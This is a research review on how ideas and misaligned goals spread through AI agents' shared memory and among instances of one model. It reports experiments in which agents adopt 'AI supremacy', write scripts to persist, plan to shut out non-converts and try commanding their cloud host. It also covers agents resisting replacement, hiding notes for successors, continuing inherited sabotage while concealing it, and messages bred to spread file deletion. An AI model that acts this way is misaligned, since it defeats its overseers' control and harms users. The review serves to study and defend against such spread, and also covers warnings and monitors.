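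An agent that grades its own work may also give two memories the same score of 0.8 when one deserves 0.8 and the other deserves 0.4. A formula that lowers all high scores will lower both by the same amount. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point in general terms and concludes that correcting such scores requires separate evidence about each memory.

*What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) measures a memory's value by running the same task with and without it, keeping the rest of the context the same. The difference in reward is the memory's value for that task. Each memory gets a separate value for each task because it may help with one and hurt with another. A memory that has no effect on the agent's performance has an average value of zero, however often it appears.

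### When users reward the wrong advice

Bad memories may also spread because people like the behavior they lead to. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, gave nine models memories that mixed sound information with misleading claims, such as claims about treating headaches with coffee. Some tests asked for advice, and others had the agent carry out a workflow, such as sharing a document. Each test had three rounds of related tasks, and the agent's responses went into its memory after each round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses, averaged from the paper's results for the nine models.

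| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, no feedback | 76 | 78 | 75 |
| Advice, biased feedback | 76 | 84 | 86 |
| Workflows, no feedback | 76 | 82 | 84 |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 75 | 86 | 90 |

Without feedback, the models didn't get worse from storing their own bad advice. Unsafe responses rose in the workflows, but Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 78 to 89 per cent even with no memory, so the later tasks were probably harder. It is cleaner to compare runs with and without feedback in the same round. By the third round, biased feedback had added about 10 percentage points for advice and 6 for workflows.

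The planted memories had a much larger effect on advice. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 27 per cent of the first-round questions without memory and 67 per cent with it. Telling the model to be critical of what it retrieved reduced the rate to 46 per cent. Giving it tools to search the web and correct its memories reduced the rate to 19 per cent, although most models became worse at spotting misleading memories in later rounds. Xie and colleagues wrote the misleading memories themselves, so they can show how such memories affect an agent but not how often an agent would write them.

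### Persistence or selection?

These experiments show that mistakes persist in memory and cause further mistakes. Selection for spreading would also require some ideas to spread further than others because of what they are like. Nam and colleagues picked their planted answers at random, so the answers had no such advantage, but models still repeated them, just as they repeated correct programs. This looks more like drift, in which models copy whichever answer happens to come first.

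Xiong and colleagues tested a memory that kept records according to how often they were used, although they didn't describe it that way. Their software deleted records that the agent had rarely retrieved in a recent period, regardless of quality. For the hospital agent with the strictest rule for adding records, this reduced the memory from 1,012 records to 302, and accuracy stayed at about 39 per cent. Across all three agents, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points, whether records were added under the strictest rule or with a language model's approval. The most-used records were therefore not much worse than the rest.

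Deleting records by judged quality had more varied effects. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when the judge knew the right answers, but fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent when the judge was a language model that didn't have them. In this case, deleting records based on a faulty measure of their quality did more harm than deleting them based on their use.

If worse lessons spread further, the most plausible reason is their breadth. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared agents before and after adding a lesson from a completed task. Many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm just outside the range where they applied, and broad, vague lessons did the most harm. Errors built up as the agent stored more lessons, especially when the system kept lessons only because they improved the episode they came from. Some harmful lessons contained valid rules, and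 narrowing them reduced the harm while keeping the benefit.

A broad lesson should also match more tasks, as "rerun failed tests first" does once it no longer mentions invoices. If broad lessons are both worse and retrieved more often, the covariance between use and value could be negative. None of these studies measured use and value together. Researchers could do so by writing a broad and a narrow version of the same advice, adding each to a copy of the same memory, counting how often each version and its descendants were retrieved, and checking whether the results got better or worse.

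Stored lessons can also stop mistakes from recurring. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested agents that repaired a failed attempt and kept a lesson from the repair. Of these repairs, 76.9 per cent still worked when the agent met the task a second time, and 67.3 per cent the third time. For agents that retried without keeping a lesson, with the same limit of two attempts per encounter, the figures were 52.4 and 42.9 per cent. But the agents applied each lesson to the task it came from, where it is least likely to be too broad.

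## Can an idea spread among the copies of one AI system?

The agents in most of those experiments worked alone, each with its own memory. A large AI system may instead run as hundreds of instances at once, which share files, exchange messages and read from a common store of notes. An idea can pass between these instances much as it passes between people, so the system is also a population, even though its developer may think of it as one AI with one job.

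Some causes of spread that we set aside for a lone reasoner apply again here. An instance may adopt a rule because other instances follow it. A dramatic result on one project can change what instances on another project look for, just as news of the burnings at Trier changed what people in other towns looked for. Replacing one instance also no longer removes an idea that others hold. Unlike the members of any human population, instances of the same model share a prior, so a message that persuades one of them, or fails to, will probably have the same effect on others in the same position.

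### Six agents on one project

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied self-propagating ideas and goals in groups of AI agents. In their first set-up, six agents worked on a coding project. They took tasks from a shared list, edited the same files and could send each other private messages. Five had ordinary instructions. The sixth agent's instructions gave it a cause and urged it to win the others over, and it could only send messages.

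Two of the causes, whale welfare and AI welfare, were mostly benign. The other two, the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans, were harmful.

The researchers couldn't know in advance which wordings would spread, so they tested each candidate in four runs and scored how well the other agents took it up. They then gave the scores to a language model, Kimi K2.5, which rewrote the candidates. They usually repeated this for nine generations. The process is closer to dog breeding than to natural selection because the researchers decided what counted as success.

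To judge whether an agent had adopted an idea, the researchers warned it at the end of a run that it was about to lose its context, and gave it one last turn to write down what mattered to it. Another model scored these notes from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as adoption. An agent that only repeated a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to go beyond what it had heard, for example by proposing its own conservation project. However, an agent that writes enthusiastic notes might still behave normally in its next job.

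Both benign causes spread well. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents began designing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, although they had no email access. The harmful causes spread less well. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. AI welfare spread among agents running on all of these models except DeepSeek, which seems not to have used its notes properly.

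Where the idea of AI supremacy did spread, it changed what the agents did. Gemini agents stopped their tasks and wrote scripts to keep the cause going. They also often discussed how to convert or shut out agents that hadn't joined, and converts sometimes started these discussions. In one run out of 20, agents took the most serious step, trying to send commands to the cloud service that hosted them.

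Much of this spread depended on the first agent's constant messages. When the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest, adoption was low.

### Chains of agents that forget

The second set-up tested whether an idea could keep spreading without its first carrier. Each agent had its own computer and two files it could edit. One was an empty file for notes. The other described the agent's character and aims, and the software inserted it into the agent's instructions every time the agent started. Two agents met, took ten turns each, and then lost their contexts. If the second agent's files now contained the idea, that agent went on to meet others that had never seen the idea.

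Suppose each carrier meets *k* new agents and passes the idea to a fraction *p* of them. Each carrier then produces *m* = *pk* new carriers on average, so the number of carriers grows if *k* is more than 1/*p*.

Papadopoulos and colleagues bred four messages for this set-up. Each asked agents to do something specific, from saving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. After a small drop at the second meeting, all four spread at a fairly steady rate. How well a carrier spread its message depended heavily on where it had stored the message.

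| Where the carrier kept the idea | Passed it on | Didn't try | Tried, but the other agent didn't adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the file that defines the agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| In another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

At 55 per cent, the number of carriers grows if each one meets more than about 1.8 new agents. At 17 per cent, each has to meet about six. Most of the gap between the two rates comes from carriers that never tried to pass the idea on. If the carriers in the second row had tried as often as those in the first, with their own success rate per attempt unchanged, they would have passed the idea on about 41 per cent of the time. An agent always reads the file that defines it, but it may not open the other files, or may take little notice of the instructions in them.

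The agents chose where to put the idea, so some of the difference could be due to reluctance: an agent that was unsure about the message might have kept it out of its defining file and also worded it more weakly. Placing the same text in one file or the other at random would settle this. Still, the result is plausible for a long-running reasoner, since a line in its standing instructions affects every task, while a line in an old project file affects a task only if a search finds it.

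### What changes and what survives

The researchers also ran the four causes through chains of up to ten meetings. Here they counted an agent as a carrier if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original cause was gone. They separately asked each carrier questions meant to bring out the cause, such as how to shut down some old AI agents.

Some of the bred wordings kept their content, but in many chains the content faded while the message kept spreading at the same rate. A message about AI rights turned into a custom of greeting the next agent respectfully. A message about American dominance turned into remarks about the kind of computer the agents were running on. Agents put the message in their own words, as models do in chains of retelling, and mixed it with the helpful character already described in their files. These changes often made the message easier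 for the next agent to accept.

The agents' practice of passing something on therefore lasted better than any particular thing they passed on. The harmful causes tended to become milder, which is reassuring, but this kind of change is less reassuring for a developer who wants many instances to hold the same values for years, because the instances could keep handing down a document whose meaning has changed.

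Breeding produced messages that kept their content because they included an instruction for each agent to copy them word for word. Agents that can copy a file exactly are much closer to Dawkins's replicators than people are.

Copying is seldom perfect, though, and the rare changes allowed a more natural kind of selection. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action messages through 20 meetings each, with no model rewriting them between generations, so any changes came from the agents themselves. Two messages changed substantially. When the researchers tested the surviving versions against the originals in 50 meetings each, some of the new versions of those two messages spread better.

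Some successful versions named the agents that had passed the message on, as if to vouch for it, and others softened its demands. But the evidence is limited. With 50 meetings, a rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and picking the best of several versions tends to exaggerate the improvement. The researchers also wiped all the other files between meetings to track the changes.

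Another comparison shows how easily we could mistake a model's habits for the effect of selection. The bred messages shared a strange style, full of talk about consciousness, echoes and networks of nodes. Kimi also used this style when the researchers asked it for fresh messages without any breeding, so its presence in the bred messages doesn't show that it spreads well. Language about nodes appeared in 86 per cent of the fresh messages and 79 per cent of the successful bred ones. Talk of resonance appeared in 29 and 22 per cent respectively.

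So the style was common mainly because Kimi tends to write that way by default, as do most of the other models they asked. The style may still have helped messages spread, since rewriting the harmful causes in plain language usually made them spread less. But plain messages could also spread well, and removing the style made little difference to most of the action messages.

### What stops the spread

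Models differed widely in how well they resisted the messages. In the chains, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put a message in the file that defined it, it deleted the message and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when the file meant to describe its character was blank. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding team, was about as susceptible to the action messages as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models tended to resist better, but capability alone did not reliably predict resistance. The researchers had bred the messages on Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash, so some of the other models' resistance may only reflect the lack of messages tailored to them.

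Agents with work to do were less susceptible than idle ones, mainly because the work distracted them. A carrier would start up, find an unfinished project in its files, and fail to mention the idea to the agent it met. Agents also trusted messages less when the researchers presented the meeting as part of a social network.

The most effective protection was a short paragraph in the agent's defining file that warned it about self-propagating ideas. With this warning, the action messages stopped spreading completely, and some warned agents persuaded the carrier to delete the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to evolve messages that could get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 attempts on Claude Haiku 4.5, no message had got further than the first agent.

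The warning works so well partly because these messages were easy to recognise. Each died out unless it included an instruction to pass it on. The researchers acknowledge that their method was unlikely to produce anything subtler. The rule "Rerun failed tests first" contains no such instruction. It spreads because instances that follow it leave behind scripts and clean reports that other instances build on. An agent watching for instructions to copy a message would have no reason to suspect the rule, and giving the agent more work would probably give the rule more chances to spread.

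### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that had tens of thousands of active AI agents at its peak, offers a test outside the laboratory. After removing a large spam campaign, Papadopoulos and colleagues searched the remaining posts, about 700,000 made up to March 2026. They used keywords to narrow these down to about 35,000, then used a language model to pick out roughly 2,000 that seemed intended to spread an idea through other agents.

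Researchers found several attempts to spread ideas among agents, but none was very successful. In the most prominent one, seven accounts posted in such close coordination that one person was probably running them all. A few other agents followed the instructions in the posts, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did. The best candidate for real spread was a mock religion for agents. Its activity continued briefly after its main promoter slowed down, but people had also heard about it, and some may have told their agents to join.

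The researchers also built a small imitation of the network and tried to breed posts that would spread through it. Some posts persuaded the first agent that read them, but that agent then mixed the idea with everything else it had been reading, and its own post persuaded no other agents. The researchers had moderate success only when they added an ordinary computer virus, a program that overwrote the reading agent's files.

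This is good evidence that openly viral messages spread poorly among unrelated agents. It is weaker evidence about instances of a single system, which have better reasons to trust one another's notes. The keyword search would also have missed a habit that spread without anyone promoting it.

### Do goals about the future have an advantage?

In the 2025 essay on memetic spread for Redwood Research, Alex Mallen, who proposed the behavioral selection model, warns that values concerned with long-term influence are especially likely to get into later instances. An instance that wants to change something over the next five years needs later instances' help, so it has a reason to make them want the same thing, whereas one that cares only about today's task has no reason to tell them about it.

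Mallen imagines an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AIs. It usually does something trivial about this, but now and then it leaves a striking note in a shared memory that people can't read easily, so that later instances will care more. The concern could eventually grow strong enough for the AI to tamper secretly with the training of future models. Mallen adds that the AI's motives might be justifiable.

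The effect could be large even if such values are rare. Suppose 99 per cent of the stray goals that instances pick up have nothing to do with the future, and instances write these into shared memory 1 per cent of the time. The other 1 per cent concern long-term influence, and instances write these down half the time. Influence-seeking goals would then make up about a third of the stray goals in memory.

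In 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* applied the argument to the reports in which AI companies assess the dangers of their models. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Companies mostly test for this before they deploy a model, and a model could pass honestly because the bad aim hasn't appeared yet. The aim might appear only when someone gives the model an unusually ambitious task, and then spread to other instances through shared files. A model that was misaligned from the start, by contrast, would have to hide it through months of training and testing. The essay concludes that spread during use is the most plausible near-term route to an AI that consistently works against its developers, though it was quite unlikely with the models of the time.

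Its main real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a period often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The case shows that a strange trait can become common after release. One instance influenced another only if Grok's own posts helped cause the later ones, and other users' posts could also have caused them.

Of the five companies whose reports the essay examined, only Anthropic explicitly discussed this kind of spread, in its report on Claude Mythos. The company argued that Mythos was not good enough at long, secret plans to spread a bad aim unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expected this argument to stop working as models improved. It proposed that Anthropic treat spread between instances as a separate risk and consider, in its overall assessment, whether a model's motives will stay the same during use.

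Commenters on Mallen's first essay gave reasons to worry less. One argued that selection among written notes is weaker than selection in reinforcement learning and has less harmful results. If training hasn't made a model seek power, notes written by the same model probably won't either. The first things to spread would be faults that developers already see in training, such as sloppy work and cheating on tests.

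The commenter also pointed out that selection for long-term success is slow. If notes survive according to how much they help over six months, there are only two rounds of selection a year. A note that doubled its lead over competing notes in each round would increase that lead fourfold in a year. An advantage of 1 per cent a day, as we saw, grows to a factor of about 38 in a year, so notes that spread quickly should crowd out notes that help over the long term.

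Mallen replied that the two situations would feel different to the AI. Almost nothing it does in a training exercise has any effect once the exercise is over. In real use, its project continues and later instances can help or ruin it, so thinking about the long term is more natural. The commenter accepted this but still expected written notes to be mostly harmless. Mallen accepted that good behaviour in training makes dangerous notes less likely, but did not think this made them the smaller of the two risks.

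Papadopoulos and colleagues' results give some support to each side. The commenter doubted that even a determined search would find notes that could turn the models of the time into schemers. Breeding found messages that persuaded Gemini 3 Flash to favor AI supremacy, but it failed with Claude Haiku 4.5. However, Haiku accepted messages that got it to delete files once the wording made this look like helpful tidying, so an instance can do harm because of a note without adopting any harmful value.

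### Notes from an agent that cannot act

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested the first step of Mallen's argument more directly in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. They gave an agent a bad goal, such as preventing its own replacement, in a session where the agent had no way to achieve it. A second agent with normal instructions and an unrelated task then inherited the first agent's memory, and this agent did have the means to achieve the goal. A run counted as a success if the first agent wrote the goal down and the second carried it out.

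This happened in 58 per cent of runs when the instructions stated the goal. Some of those instructions also hinted that the agent should carry the goal into later sessions, so that figure is weak evidence of what agents do by themselves. When the instructions described only what the agent valued, with no goal and no mention of passing anything on, it happened in 18 per cent of runs, ranging from 4 per cent for Mistral Medium to 62 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never happened with neutral instructions.

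The 18 per cent figure supports Mallen's view, because it shows that agents can work out for themselves that a note will serve their values later. It doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use, since the researchers searched for instructions that would produce the behaviour, separately for each model and scenario, and then measured the behaviour under the most effective ones they found.

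Das and colleagues also put up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two agents. In five of the eight cases where the memory grew a lot, the last agent was still almost as likely to act on the note. The effect faded in the three most harmful cases, in one of them because an agent in between added a warning that the note was malicious. The sessions in between could add to the memory but not delete anything, so the note was certain to remain there. The test shows that a trusted note can keep its influence among many others. This didn't require the note to multiply or one use of it to cause the next.

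### Taking over work that has already gone wrong

An instance can also pick up a bad goal when it takes over another instance's unfinished work, as some models did in the experiments on inherited goal drift. Researchers have begun similar tests with deliberate misconduct.

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, placed four Claude models in simulated jobs as safety researchers at an AI company. None of the models sabotaged research they had started themselves. AISI then gave them histories in which an earlier agent had already begun sabotaging the research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent and Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, while Opus 4.7 never did. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued,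 it mentioned the sabotage in its reasoning while its visible work looked innocent, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

At 7 per cent, sabotage that passed from each instance to a single successor would almost always die out within a step or two. For the sabotage to keep going, each saboteur's work would have to reach more than 14 successors. That could happen if the work were a file that hundreds of instances used.

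These percentages could be too low for instances of a single system. When asked, the models could tell AISI's scenarios from real use, and they may have behaved better because of it. They may also have noticed that somebody else had written the history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test of this kind, in which the researchers asked each model afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly denied writing them in 88 per cent of cases. The test included no histories of real misconduct by the same model for comparison, so the model might have denied writing those too.

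A real successor would be reading text by a copy of itself, and another of their experiments suggests that this matters. They asked Opus 4.5 harmless questions, such as whether it preferred indie games or blockbusters, and inserted reasoning into its answers that argued for the option it didn't favour. Opus detected the insertion 34 per cent of the time. When the inserted reasoning imitated samples of its own writing, it detected the insertion 6 per cent of the time and was somewhat less likely to return to its usual preference. A model may therefore be more likely to continue a copy's misconduct than a stranger's, but nobody has yet compared the two directly.

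### Planted ideas and unplanted ones

In all of these experiments, people supplied the idea. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose the causes and the actions, Das and colleagues chose the goals or the values behind them, and AISI's testers had a model write the sabotage. The results therefore show what can happen to a bad idea once an instance has it, but not how often instances would come up with one or whether it would spread well. The versions that improved over 20 meetings come closest to an idea of the agents' own, because agents made the changes, but even those began as messages that researchers had bred to spread.

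Several cases have arisen without anyone planting an idea. Das and colleagues note that an early version of a Claude model left hidden notes for future instances of itself, and that OpenAI models wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of their own contexts, including instructions to conceal mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a security test in which one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Agents in later, separate runs of the same challenge found and used these.

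Instances do write to one another unprompted, and sometimes the messages have their intended effect. But the later agents in AISI's test had the same problem to solve, and the notes were useful for solving it. The notes are therefore more like the clerk's tax rate, which gets used because customers keep asking for it, than like a self-propagating idea. None of the published descriptions tracks an unplanted idea through several generations of instances to check whether each use of it led to further use.

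Developers could fairly easily keep the records needed to find such an idea. Mallen suggests tracking how often other work refers to each memory, and looking for memories that change how instances behave. Mallen also suggests using a copy of the AI without access to the shared memory to monitor the others. That copy couldn't have picked up an idea from the notes, but it might miss a problem that it could recognise only by reading them.

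## Would a far more capable AI weed such ideas out?

Current models often can't find the bad ideas in their shared memory, but a far more capable AI might notice that a rule is useless, work out why it keeps coming back, and get rid of it for good. If every copy could do this, developers wouldn't need to keep one copy away from the memory. Hobson's objection to Kokotajlo, that memes might affect people strongly without affecting AIs, would then hold for the AIs that matter most.

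### Why repetition should add nothing

An ideal Bayesian's beliefs depend only on its prior and its evidence. Suppose the billing reasoner thinks timing glitches and real faults equally likely, then sees a result that is twice as likely if glitches are to blame. Its odds should move to 2 to 1 in favour of glitches. If it writes this conclusion down and reads the note five times, the odds should stay at 2 to 1, because it has already counted the result the note is based on. A reasoner that mistook each reading for a new result would end up at 64 to 1.

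The order of the evidence doesn't affect what an ideal Bayesian ends up believing, so a lucky result on the first day has no more influence than the same result on the last. An ideal Bayesian also works out every consequence of its evidence at once. It never has to choose which notes to read, so ideas don't compete for its attention. It could still start with a bad prior, or hold a belief that keeps it from gathering evidence, but it would not find an idea more credible just because it had used it.

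A real AI can imitate parts of this. It could list the observations behind each belief, so that it never counts the same observation twice. *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice* discusses a similar suggestion for people, which is to separate impressions based on evidence they have verified themselves from beliefs that also draw on what others think. Otherwise two people can each become more confident because the other has.

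A more capable reasoner could also check its rules faster. In our earlier example, a test took ten minutes and was worth running only on rules that the reasoner would use more than 50 times. If a more capable reasoner could run the same test in six seconds, every rule would be worth testing before its first use. Ordinary software can do much of this work, such as repeating a calculation or comparing a rule with the logs. The reasoner also has a good reason to run these tests, since bad rules interfere with whatever it is trying to do.

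Goals are harder to examine than rules, because the reasoner is already acting on them. The cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich wrote *The Robot's Rebellion* about how people can pursue their own interests instead of those of their genes and memes. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he explains that people can criticise a goal by treating it as one they might have and reasoning about what would follow. This takes much mental effort, because they have to keep the imagined goal separate from the ones they are acting on. An AI might do it more easily by starting a copy of itself without the goal and comparing the results.

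### Ideas that survive criticism

Deutsch gives a reason to expect ideas that survive criticism to be good. In his essay for Taking Children Seriously, later reworked for *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he points out that a gene can be tested only by building an organism, while a person can reject an idea by thinking about what it means. People test thousands of ideas in their imagination for each one they try in practice.

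Deutsch calls a meme rational if it lasts because people examine it and keep finding it useful, and anti-rational if it lasts by disabling their ability to criticise it. His examples of anti-rational memes are mostly religious. Some parents who have stopped believing still give their children a religious education, because abandoning the practice would be too painful emotionally.

An anti-rational meme can spread even if it is false, as long as it fits real weaknesses in people's minds. If children who fear a certain hobgoblin grow up to frighten their own children with it, the story will spread. It may even spread better because the hobgoblin doesn't exist, which leaves storytellers free to give it whatever features are most frightening.

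Deutsch expects rational memes to do better in a society that changes quickly. Different people like different false ideas, and their tastes change, but a deep truth has a better chance of staying useful to many people with different purposes.

This argument is weaker for a lone reasoner, because it depends on having many different critics. Suppose each critic has a 30 per cent chance of accepting a false idea. If 20 critics judge it independently, the chance that they all accept it is about one in 29 billion. If they all share the same blind spot, the chance is still 30 per cent. A reasoner that checks an idea 20 times is closer to the second case, so a false idea only has to fit the weaknesses of one mind. Doing many kinds of work would help, because each kind tests the idea in a different way.

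### Wolves, dogs and cats

In a 2023 paper, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will make AIs selfish. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Hendrycks argued that AIs competing in a market will meet all three, and that evolution usually produces creatures that put themselves first.

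Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that dog breeding meets the same conditions. Many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders didn't let aggressive dogs reproduce. The traits that selection favours therefore depend on who or what controls reproduction. So far people have decided which AIs to develop and release, which Boudry and Friederich compare to domestication.

Boudry and Friederich don't assume that domesticated AIs would be safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants by accident because they didn't understand the genes involved. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AIs could become dangerously selfish if they "went feral" and competed to copy themselves without supervision.

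Boudry and Friederich apply the same argument to memes. Thinking of memes as selfish is most useful when people copy one another without much thought, and less useful when people deliberately revise their traditions, as they do with legal systems. Boudry and Friederich expect this trend to continue as intelligence increases. They see no reason why a superintelligent AI would leave its own development to blind selection, though they call this tentative and speculative.

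Their argument is mainly about whole AIs, but we can likewise ask who controls which of an AI's ideas get used again. In many current systems, search software picks the notes that most resemble the task, and nobody judges whether they should be used again. Boudry and Friederich note that many people consider house cats only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Notes are in a similar position if an AI approves each one when writing it but leaves later retrieval to the search software.

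Boudry and Friederich also mention Darwin's "unconscious selection", in which breeders change a breed just by favouring certain animals. An AI could change its rules in the same way by keeping the ones it finds convenient. A more capable AI could control this process much better, but it would have to notice it and put effort into controlling it.

### What intelligence doesn't fix

Intelligent people are generally less biased, as we would expect if ability protected people from bad ideas. Stanovich reports correlations of 0.45 to 0.55 between cognitive ability and skills such as probabilistic reasoning, and of 0.25 to 0.35 between ability and avoiding errors such as overconfidence.

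The exception is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. Stanovich writes in *The Bias that Divides Us* (Quillette, 2020) that it doesn't correlate with intelligence, education or open-minded thinking. People who are very biased about one subject aren't especially likely to be biased about another, but some beliefs reliably produce more bias than others. He suggests that beliefs may differ in how strongly they repel ideas that contradict them.

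We would expect a self-propagating idea to behave that way, but there is a simpler explanation. People may just care more about some subjects than others, and defend their beliefs about those subjects harder.

Relying on existing beliefs is also often reasonable, as when a student gets a result that contradicts the law of gravity and doubts the equipment. Stanovich thinks this goes wrong when people rely on a conviction, something they want to be true, instead of a belief based on evidence. An AI may find it hard to tell the two apart in its own notes after repeated summaries have removed the sources and hedges.

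*A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of another of Stanovich's books, describes a survey of a Mensa club in Canada, which admits people based on their IQ scores. Of the members who responded, 44 per cent believed in astrology. A commenter pointed out that people who join Mensa may not be typical of intelligent people, so the survey is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

We should be cautious about applying the evidence from people to AIs. Differences in intelligence among people may be small compared with the difference between people and a future AI. Developers can also train an AI to criticise its own work. *The Function of Reason* (Sperber, 2017) argues that the basic functions of human reason are social, so people may fail at examining themselves partly because reason serves a different purpose. The human evidence mainly shows that we can't assume greater ability automatically brings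 resistance to bad ideas, and the differences between current models suggest the same.

### Too much to check, and nothing else to check it with

Even a very fast reasoner can't check everything, because ideas that are harmless separately can do harm together. For example, "rerun failed tests first" is worse when combined with "release when the reports are clean". A reasoner that checked 1,000 combinations a second could check all of the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 rules in 14 hours. Checking the roughly 167 billion groups of three would take more than five years, and the rules would have changed by then.

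The reasoner also has to judge its ideas by some standard, which is itself one of its ideas. Suppose the billing reasoner considers a rule sound if the nightly reports have been clean since it adopted the rule. The rerun rule would pass because it hides failures. A more intelligent reasoner using the same standard would reach the same wrong answer faster.

Stanovich calls examining one's own ideas a "Neurathian project", after the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their knowledge to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it. *Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia*, a Times Higher Education review of Stanovich's book, likewise describes science as a meme that we can use to filter other memes.

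The reasoner could still catch some bad ideas by using customer complaints to test its trust in the nightly reports, and the logs to test the complaints. If a standard implies a prediction, the reasoner could also check it against what happens next. The method fails when several bad ideas support one another, as when the rerun rule keeps the reports clean and the clean reports justify the rule. The reasoner would then have to question both at once, and it might have no reason to suspect either.

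### When careful reasoning does harm

More reasoning can also make a bad idea more dangerous. In *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), Phil Goetz observes that adult converts to a religion are often more zealous than people who grew up with it. People raised in a religion learn which of its rules everyone ignores. New converts may read the scriptures and try to follow every instruction in them.

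Goetz compares these habits of ignoring things to antibodies. The habits are often illogical, but they let people hold a dangerous idea without acting on it. Someone who learns to reason more consistently may lose these habits but still hold the idea.

His evidence is mostly anecdotal. One commenter suggested instead that converts are zealous because changing religion takes some zeal in the first place. But the argument doesn't depend on religion. *Buckets and memetic immune disorders* restates it in terms of logic. If a reasoner believes P and works out that P implies Q, it will come to believe Q too, so a mistake in P spreads to Q.

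Suppose the billing reasoner has a rule never to leave a fault unfixed, and has only applied it to its own company's software. It then notices that the rule isn't limited to that software, so when it finds a fault in a customer's system, it breaks in and fixes it. The reasoning is valid, but the rule was too broad from the start, and only the reasoner's habit of applying it narrowly had prevented harm.

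Sound reasoning should also work from conclusions back to premises, because a bad conclusion is evidence against the premises. Suppose the reasoner is 90 per cent sure of the rule (P), thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that it should break into customers' systems (Q), and has treated the two as unrelated. When it sees that P implies Q, it has to rule out the case where P is true and Q is false, which had a probability of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The remaining cases had a total probability of 0.145, including 0.045 for the case where both are true. Its confidence should therefore fall from 90 to 31 per cent in the rule and rise from 5 to 34 per cent in the conclusion. If it refuses to lower its confidence in the rule, it will wrongly end up at least 90 per cent sure that it should break in.

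Goetz suggests treating repulsion at one's own conclusion as a warning. That would have helped Huckleberry Finn, an example Stanovich uses and Blackmore recounts in *The Robot's Rebellion*, a review of Stanovich's book. Huck wants to help his friend Jim escape from slavery, although everything he has been taught implies that this is wrong. But Stanovich also thinks people should override some natural reactions, such as the urge to stare at someone who looks unusual. An AI could treat an unexplained reluctance like an unexplained rule, and find out what it was for before dropping it.

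### How much checking is enough?

We can estimate how much checking it takes to stop a bad idea. Suppose that without any checks, the odds of finding the bad idea in use rather than its rival grow by a fraction *s* each round. Suppose also that the reasoner catches and removes each copy with probability *p* per round. The odds then change each round by a factor of

(1 + *s*)(1 − *p*)

The idea spreads only if this is above 1, meaning *p* must be below *s*/(1 + *s*). The table shows how long an unchecked idea takes to go from odds of one in a million to even odds, and the catch rate above which the idea shrinks.

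| Advantage per round | Rounds to reach even odds, unchecked | Catch rate needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13,800 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1,390 | 1% |
| 10% | 145 | 9% |
| 50% | 34 | 33% |

These numbers are encouraging. If a round lasts an hour, an idea with an advantage of 0.1 per cent takes about 19 months to reach even odds, and the reasoner can stop it by catching one copy in a thousand each round. An idea with a 50 per cent advantage is much harder to stop, but its sudden growth should be easier to notice.

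The catch rate, *p*, depends on how often the reasoner checks each idea and how well it recognises faults. If it has 20,000 notes, checks 20 of them at random each round and recognises the fault half the time, *p* is 0.05 per cent. An idea with an advantage of 0.1 per cent would still spread, though it would take about 27,700 rounds to reach even odds. Checking 40 notes per round would be just enough to stop it spreading.

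These figures assume that the reasoner never removes good ideas by mistake. If it wrongly removes the rival with probability *q*, the factor becomes (1 + *s*)(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). When *p* and *q* are equal, checking doesn't affect which idea wins, so a vague standard that rejects good and bad ideas equally often is useless, however many it rejects.

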